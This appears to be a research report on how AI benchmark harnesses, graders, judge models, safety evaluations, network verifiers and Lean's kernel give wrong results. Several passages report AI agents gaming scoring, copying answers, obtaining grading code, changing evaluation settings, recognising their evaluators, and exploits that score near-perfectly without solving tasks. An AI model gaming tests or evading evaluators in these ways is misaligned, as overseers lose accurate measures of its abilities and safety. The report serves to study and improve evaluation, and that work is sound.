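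Vibecheck came second in both rankings. In the main one, it solved 3,108 instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, which has been in development for years. PyRAT came third with 2,679. Vibecheck also answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly and had the highest score on SoundnessBench. The laboratory that develops Vibecheck also develops nnenum, an older tool that had 58 incorrect results.

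An AI agent can quickly produce a verifier that competes with the best, but it is harder to tell whether that verifier is sound. Its 1,161 counterexamples are reliable because the organizers ran the network on each one, but the competition established only that no other tool refuted the verifier's 1,947 proofs.

That test was weaker than it appears from the numbers. A false proof can be caught only on an instance that has a counterexample, and on nearly all of those Vibecheck found the counterexample itself. Comparing the results for each benchmark shows at least 22 instances where α,β-CROWN was credited with a counterexample and Vibecheck was not. Vibecheck seems to have given no answer on these, which is correct for a tool that cannot decide, but it may have run out of time. Even if each instance were a fair test of its proof code, 22 passes would only rule out a false-proof rate above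 about 13%, with 95% confidence.

Agreement with other tools is some evidence that Vibecheck's proofs are correct. Vibecheck did not report more proofs than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark in the main ranking, so α,β-CROWN probably also proved most of the instances that Vibecheck did. But the two tools could share a mistake, because Vibecheck adjusts its bounds in the style of α-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, and both tools can call Gurobi.

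None of this is specific to software written by AI. PyRAT's 1,586 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 1,982 passed the same test, and α,β-CROWN had a clean record in 2024, the same year Zhou and colleagues published false proofs it had produced because of the pooling bug. The other evidence differs, though. Researchers have published and examined the older tools' methods and code for years, whereas Vibecheck is a few months old and its developers describe its main solver as "maybe new".

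## How often do evaluation harnesses and graders give the wrong score?

Claims about language models and the agents built on them usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that come with a harness and a grader. Nobody has measured an overall error rate for these harnesses and graders. Audits of widely used benchmarks have found faults that affect from a few percent of the tasks to nearly all of them, depending on the benchmark and which faults the auditors looked for.

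A benchmark's scores are trustworthy only if it has both task validity and outcome validity, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Task validity means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the system completed the task.

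### Six kinds of fault

The most familiar fault is a test too weak to reject a wrong answer. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and asks a system to write a patch, or code change, that fixes the bug. The grader runs the project's own tests on the patched code. In one task, a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that the original test used only data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only x had gaps.

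Tests can also reject a correct answer. OpenAI gives an example in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without using that function name fails with an import error.

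Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. One task in ScienceAgentBench required the system to analyze a particular data file, but Tu and colleagues found that the reference solution read a different one. In BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, a reference program silently dropped two samples that the instructions did not mention.

A broken environment can make a task impossible. One task in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, involves the battery percentage. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virtual machine had no battery data to display.

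An environment can also report success when nothing has happened. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, a tool returns a message saying it has updated a record, although by design it never changes any. The grader counts this message as evidence of the update, so the score measures only whether the agent sent a well-formed request.

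String matching compares the text of an answer with an expected text and ignores what the answer means. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, checks some replies only for certain phrases, so a reply that contains them passes whatever else it says. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the grader made the reverse mistake and failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations.

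Model graders avoid this rigidity but are unreliable in other ways. On WebArena tasks where the right answer is "not applicable", the model grader accepted an empty reply. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, chosen to cover the main types of failure, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Without one, agreement can look high just by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

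### Passing without doing the task

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist. They collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards, and assessed ten of them in detail. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They then ran experiments to measure the size of the errors.

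| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents are not fully isolated from the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics cards) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
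| WebArena | Loose string matching and an unvalidated model grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. But the database is also unchanged if the agent never replies, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 35%. On the retail tasks, doing nothing would score only 6%.

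Not every airline score was 38 points too high, because an agent that understood the rules and refused for the right reason deserved its points. The grader could not distinguish that agent from one that did nothing. τ-bench scores also depend on the language model that plays the customer. Caban cites a study in which changing that model moved success rates on the retail tasks by up to 9 points.

In OSWorld, the grader finds information on live websites by its position in the page's code. When the sites changed their layouts and addresses, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks stopped working. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent, by 28 points. The broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the loss was 28 points only if the agent could otherwise have completed all of them. If it couldn't, 28 points is an upper limit.

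The checklist also helped its developers find flaws in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, where the fixes removed an overestimate of 33 points.

### SWE-bench after three reviews

SWE-bench is the most scrutinized agent benchmark, and each review has found faults that the previous one missed. OpenAI organized the first review in 2024, when 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) reports that the developers flagged 61.1% of these tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that the review discarded 68.3% in total. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from the rest and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

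Yu and colleagues then looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. They had a language model write extra tests and ran them on agents' patches and on the project developers' reference patch. If the two patches behaved differently, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had missed an error. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks and in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. On these tasks, 15.7% of the passing patches in Verified and 28.4% of those in Lite were wrong.

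The harness also had a bug in how it read results from the log that the tests print. When the entry for a test ran over two lines, the harness could record a comment as the name of the test. Fixing this changed the list of tests to check in more than half of the tasks in both sets, and exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. The extra tests had also caught some of these patches.

The graders had counted 345 wrong patches as successes. Rescoring them as failures changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard (24.4%) and 18 of the 44 on the Lite leaderboard (40.9%). The scores changed much less. On Verified, the top agent dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied. Ranks changed so often because many agents' scores were within a point or two of each other.

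These are minimum figures. The method needs at least one patch that passed the original tests, so it could not examine the roughly one-fifth of Verified tasks and one-quarter of Lite tasks that no agent had solved.

OpenAI's second review covered the hard tasks. By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

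- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the implementation, like the function name in the diagram task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, for example, but the tests checked the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 struggled with them. The other 362 tasks in the benchmark were not audited. The figure corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500.

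Tests that reject right answers also favor models that have seen the solution. The projects are public, so their code often ends up in training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One needed an "edit_only" parameter that the task description does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have introduced this parameter.

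OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026 it retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software engineers identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%), while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 (27.4%). The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

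Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Most audits look for faulty tasks, but Dong and colleagues checked individual verdicts. They used 150 published recordings in which an agent was officially scored as failing a web or desktop task. Two AI models reviewed every recording. Two groups of people separately reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

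Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were judged wrong. In 16 of these, the agent had completed the task but the grader had rejected the result, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. With a sample of this size, the true share of wrong verdicts could be from 10% to 22%.

The rates differed with the method of grading. In WebArena, which relies partly on matching text, 5 of 23 failure verdicts were wrong. AssistantBench also had 5 of 23, but all five came from broken tasks, with problems such as search engines that returned errors or required proof that the visitor was human. WorkArena checks specific records and fields in a business application, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among its 24 failures. A sample that small, however, cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 12%.

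Dong and colleagues studied only failures, so their audit can't show how many of the recorded successes were wrong.

### AI models as auditors

Human review is slow and can miss a lot, as the history of SWE-bench shows. Two groups tried using AI models to inspect the benchmarks.

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which uses a language model to find contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment description. They ran it on two benchmarks. In one, the 102-task ScienceAgentBench, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed.

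The second benchmark is a better test of the method because experts had already reviewed it independently. They had revised 17 of 50 BIXBench tasks, and Tu and colleagues broke those revisions down into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of these exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The models also flagged the two dropped samples, which the experts had not flagged. The audit cost less than $15.

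The drawback is that someone has to check many reports. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 that did not match a known issue and found five more places where the parts of a task probably contradicted each other.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, asked how high a score an agent could get without solving any tasks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then write a program that exploits them. It reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The researchers sorted the flaws into eight classes. The table shows how many benchmarks had an exploit that relied on each class as a major flaw. Some benchmarks count toward more than one class.

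| Class of flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can influence | 4 |
| The answers are within the agent's reach | 2 |
| The grader executes material that the agent controls | 2 |
| String matching is too loose | 1 |
| The grading logic has gaps | 1 |
| Text in an answer can manipulate a model grader | 0 |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | 0 |

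Wang and colleagues confirmed the results by running each exploit through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions available to a model under test. On nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld, the exploits reached nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. These runs confirm only the flaws that the exploits used, not all 219.

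They also don't show how often models cheat in practice, though Wang and colleagues cite two cases. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. The evaluation organization METR observed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming the scoring in more than 30% of runs.

Models can also write the graders. Zhang and colleagues, who built Veritas for this purpose, had eight agent programs write graders with the same underlying model, then compared the graders' verdicts with official ones that had passed extra checks. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, κ ranged from 0.16 to 0.79. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.47, mainly because some programs often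 failed to deliver a grader. The graders they did deliver erred mostly by rejecting correct solutions.

### The arithmetic of grader error

Suppose a system really succeeds in a share s of its tasks. The grader passes a share a of the failures and fails a share b of the successes. A task can then earn a pass in two ways, either as a real success that the grader recognizes or as a failure that it misses, so the observed success rate is

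p = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose the true success rate is s = 0.30, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction a = 0.10 of failures and wrongly fails a fraction b = 0.05 of successes. Real successes then contribute 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 to the measured success rate, and false passes contribute 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. The measured success rate is 35.5% instead of 30%, and about one pass in five is false.

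The two errors cancel out when s = a/(a + b), which is two-thirds in this example. The grader scores systems below that success rate too high and systems above it too low. A system that never succeeds would score 10%, and a perfect one would score 95%.

The distortion is greatest when real successes are rare. If the system succeeds on only 1% of tasks, its benchmark score is nearly 11%, and more than 90% of the passes are false.

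Running more trials does not help, because it narrows the statistical uncertainty around p without bringing p any closer to s. If someone knows a and b, though, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

s = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.30. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that, in practice, evaluators have to estimate a and b from a calibration set, a sample of answers for which people have determined the right verdict.

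The rate b is the share of real successes that graders wrongly reject, so an audit of failures alone does not give it directly. Dong and colleagues found that graders had wrongly rejected a completed task in 10.7% of the recorded failures. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and the same 10.7% applies to its 60 recorded failures. About 6.4 of those failures were then real successes. If none of the 40 passes was false, the agent really completed 46.4 tasks, and b is 6.4/46.4, or about 14%.

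### When the correction fails

The correction depends on accurate estimates of a and b. Suppose people check 100 wrong answers and find that the grader passed 10 of them. The best estimate of a is 10%, but the true value could be from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With an observed rate of 35.5% and b = 0.05, the corrected success rate is then between 23% and 34%. This range is wider than the 5.5-point error the correction was supposed to remove.

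A poor grader makes this worse because the formula divides by 1 − a − b. If a and b are both 0.45, the divisor is 0.10, and a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. When a + b = 1, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, so no correction is possible.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case close to this limit, in which Mistral Large graded biology answers written by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. The divisor was 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247, so the grader may have been no better than chance.

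The correction can also fail with a good grader if the error rates change from one model to the next. Suppose evaluators measured a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 on an older model that succeeds 30% of the time. A newer model has the same success rate, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader passes 30% of them. The observed rate is 0.285 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.495. Evaluators who used the old values of a and b would calculate a true rate of 46% and report a 16-point improvement, even though the true rate had not changed.

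A stronger model could easily have this effect. A weak model's patch may not run at all, which any test will detect, while a stronger model's wrong patch may work in common cases and fail only in rare ones, like the curve-fitting patch that failed when only x had gaps. b can also change, because a model that remembers the function name the tests require will have fewer correct patches rejected than an equally capable model that has never seen it.

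Fiedler observed large differences of this kind. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the divisor was 0.382, four times as large as for Gemma's answers. In one comparison of Qwen and Gemma, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores led to the better model being ranked as worse with high confidence. In simulations, when the grader was poor and its quality differed enough between the two models being compared, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

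To avoid this, evaluators can have people label a separate sample of each model's answers, but that takes some of the labor that automatic grading was supposed to save. Even a separate sample doesn't help if the model exploits the grader on every task. In that case a = 1 and b = 0, so the divisor is zero and the observed score is 100% whatever the model can really do.

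## Do the evaluations behind safety decisions have the same faults?

Companies and governments use some evaluations to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, or whether to warn the public. These evaluations have the same parts as ordinary benchmarks, and similar faults have turned up in them.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools" but gives little guidance on what these should be (El Filali and Bedar, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, 2026). Developers therefore set most of the tests and thresholds themselves. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before releasing its model Astra, the company decided from preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out this level, and it expanded the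 testing of its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published with the model, covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment.

These tests fall into three groups, and a different fault is dangerous in each.

| What the test looks for | Claim it may support | Example of a fault that gives false assurance |
|---|---|---|
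| Dangerous capabilities | The model cannot break into a company network | A broken task hides a real ability |
| Harmful answers | The model refuses to help with crimes | The grader labels harmful answers as harmless |
| Misbehavior | The model does not cheat or sabotage its work | The model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual |

### How a broken task hides an ability

Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model passes at least 50% of 20 hacking tasks, but a bug makes five of the tasks impossible. The model passes 9 of the other 15, which is 60%. Its score is 9/20, or 45%, so the company concludes that it doesn't need the safeguards.

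If a share f of the tasks is broken, a model with a true success rate s scores s(1 − f). With a quarter of the tasks broken, a model needs a true rate of 67% to reach the 50% threshold. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error. With 450 passes in 1,000 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 42% to 48%, entirely below the threshold.

A common sanity check is whether stronger models score higher than weaker ones. The faulty test would pass this check, because a weaker model with a true rate of 40% would score 30% and still rank below the stronger one. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes this limit in a system that uses such checks to build coding benchmarks at Meta. The checks cannot catch unclear tasks that lower every model's score alike. Engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged five to be wrong.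 In all five, the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description left out details that the grader required. The sample is small and the tasks were ordinary programming, but in a test for dangerous abilities, wrongly failing a model's solutions would make the model look safer than it is.

A limit on computing power can have the same effect without any bug. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that raising the limits on how much computing power agents may use changes their measured capability. Readers therefore need to know the limit to interpret a score. Anthropic had to correct this detail in one section of the Opus 4.8 card, where it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

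### A head start in the hardest hacking test

A setup error can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. The range's designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

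*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error had given the model extra access at the start. The test also had no security team watching the network, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a success rate below about 78% with 95% confidence for the network as AISI set it up, but they don't show how often the model would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

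The comparison between models is more reliable than the success rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that this access alone was not enough to break in.

AISI reported success in "every completed run", which excludes the run interrupted by a crash. Counting that run as a failure would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score to 92% for a reason unrelated to its ability. But excluding a run requires someone to decide that the model did not cause the problem.

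### METR's repairs to its tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR prioritizes measurements that people use to assess risks from autonomous AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization looks for errors. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the model may have cheated. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

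In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks. It removed 15 of the original 170 and changed 53 others, or 40% of the set in total. It generally did so because a task's description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring code had errors. For 13 of the tasks, METR changed only the estimate of how long a person would need.

The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also added 73 tasks and changed its evaluation software, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the repairs. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide.

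### A mistake in the statistics

METR (2026) later corrected an error in the formula that turns the pass rates into a time horizon. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR's code fits h and β to the results, but until March 3, 2026 it also penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow.

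For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their 50% time horizons were too high. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and the same mistake generally made that figure too low.

The formula can give unexpected results even without the mistake. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. A broken easy task could therefore raise the published horizon by causing the model to fail.

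METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the public tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR suspects that this is due to a few tasks on which the model did well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

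### Corrections in system cards

Anthropic has also corrected the results of a misbehavior test. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, contained incorrect numbers for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", which gives a coding agent tasks it cannot complete. The company published the right numbers on August 5, in a document about its next model, but did not correct the original card until September 2. The changelog entry does not say how large the error was.

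Other corrections are too small to affect a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the score on MMMU-Pro, a general test of understanding images and text, from 70.7% to 70.6%. A week later the company updated another score. Changelogs record only the errors someone noticed, so they cannot show how common errors are.

### Judges that miss harmful answers

To test whether a model gives harmful answers, evaluators usually send it dangerous requests and ask another language model, the judge, to label each reply. If the judge labels harmful replies as harmless, the tested model looks safer than it is.

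In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 replies, half of which people had labeled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, such as a story, and checked that a person still gave them almost identical labels. In another test, they added harmless text before and after each reply, without removing the harmful part. The table shows how many of the harmful replies each judge missed.

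| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but it missed every harmful reply once the harmless text was added. Each percentage is based on only 50 harmful replies, so HarmBench went from missing 6 replies to missing 18.

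A change in style can make a model look safer. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful. On the original replies, the HarmBench judge caught 88% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones, so at those rates it would report a harmful rate of 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.22 = 28.6%. On stories, it missed more of the harmful replies but wrongly flagged only 14% of the harmless ones. It would then report 19.0%, a third lower, although the model would be just as harmful.

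### The wording of the judge's instructions

The instructions given to a judge can affect a safety score as much as the replies being graded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used each version to grade the same replies from six models to 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

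Most of this variation came from small differences in wording. Among versions with the same structure and the same kind of introduction, the rate still varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. One of the stricter versions gave the judge the title "seasoned content safety specialist", while a more lenient one used "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title cannot fully explain the difference, because the corresponding version without a job title was also stricter.

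The harmful rate changed most for requests about copyrighted material, by 39.6 points. It changed by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. That is reassuring for these more dangerous topics, although 4.3 points is still large next to an average harmful rate of 5.5%. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the experiment shows that the versions disagree but not which is right.

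Clearer rules may not help if the judge does not follow them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with added context and different definitions of safety. The judges could use new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their existing standard of safety.

### Judges that exaggerate attacks

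Judges can also make a model look less safe than it is, particularly when researchers test attacks on its safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies to attacks and plain harmful requests, all flagged as harmful by the judge from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. People agreed for only 1,437 of them, or 22%. They counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so the share that was dangerous in practice may be even smaller.

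The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the replies. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. "Best-of-N" sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will wrongly flag about ten in 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack but was the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

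The title overstates how unreliable judges are in general, because the study covers only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. These are likely to be harder to judge than an ordinary refusal. Because the study leaves out unflagged replies, it also cannot measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, which is the number that matters most for false assurance.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge assessed 54% of the replies correctly overall, but only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong. Like verifiers that share a library, the judges did not independently confirm each other's verdicts.

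### When the tested system can affect the test

An evaluation of a capable agent has to account for the possibility that the agent will cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Undetected cheating raises a capability score, so it usually makes a model look more dangerous.

An agent that knows it is being tested could cause the opposite error, because it might behave well only during the test. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

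According to OpenAI, agents being evaluated at the company changed evaluation settings and obtained grading code in July 2026. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a harness is secure from the system it tests.

### Many tests and expert judgment

Developers can reply that they don't base safety decisions on a single score, and using several tests does make it easier to recognize a danger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets of hacking tests. Its success rate rose from 17% to 39% on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, and from 27% to 59% on complete attack scenarios. AISI also found a large improvement with its own simulated network. A bug in one test could not explain all these results, so the setup error in Zero Energy does not undermine the conclusion that the newer model is much better at hacking.

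Ruling out a danger is harder because the same fault can lower several scores at once. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If any misses come from one fault that affects all five tests, such as a low limit on computing power, the chance is still 10%.

Some evaluators do share software. In its January revision, METR replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect. Because METR had both harnesses, it could first compare them by running five models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had an estimated horizon of 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, and GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect. Both models had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria, possibly because of differences in the prompts and tools. On the revised tasks, however, the estimates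 were almost the same.

A large number of tests can also leave gaps. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none about self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. Specialized tests cover some of these topics. AISI's RepliBench, for example, measures abilities needed for self-replication.

Experts can notice problems that an automatic grader misses, as METR's reviewers do when they change the scores of suspicious runs. But experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against a decision to raise a risk level.

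OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out a Critical rating is a sensible way to handle such uncertainty, but it works only if the experts know they are uncertain. In the example with five broken tasks, they would see a score of 45% with a narrow confidence interval and have little reason to suspect that the model was above the threshold.

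## Can proof assistants be trusted as the final check?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. The software for finding proofs is large and complicated, so it will have bugs, as neural network verifiers do. Most of these bugs are harmless because the finished proof has to pass a kernel, a much smaller program that alone decides whether to accept it. Users then have to trust only the kernel and whatever it runs on.

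In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found a series of bugs in the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant used for mathematics and software. Several of these let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every statement is a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in reverse order. The kernel checks the proof by checking that the function has the type "if A and B, then B and A".

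Programs called tactics search for proofs and produce most of these objects, which people rarely write by hand. AI models increasingly write the instructions for the tactics. If a tactic has a bug, it normally produces an object of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects.

The statement False is a type with no objects, so no valid proof of it exists. A kernel that accepts a proof of False is useless as a check, because anyone can use that proof to derive any other statement, including 0 = 1 or any safety property.

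Some safety claims already depend on such kernels. Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check the theory behind his neural network certifier. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, describes a project to verify the Signal protocol and the code that implements it. The protocol secures the messages of more than 100 million people. AI agents also write software along with proofs about it. *Who watches the watchers*, from kirancodes.me, describes ten agents that built and proved a version of the compression library zlib.

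Proof assistants could also be used for security certification. According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches its specification. If a supplier used Lean for this proof, a soundness bug would leave the proof in doubt until someone rechecked it with a repaired kernel.

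### A leftover assumption

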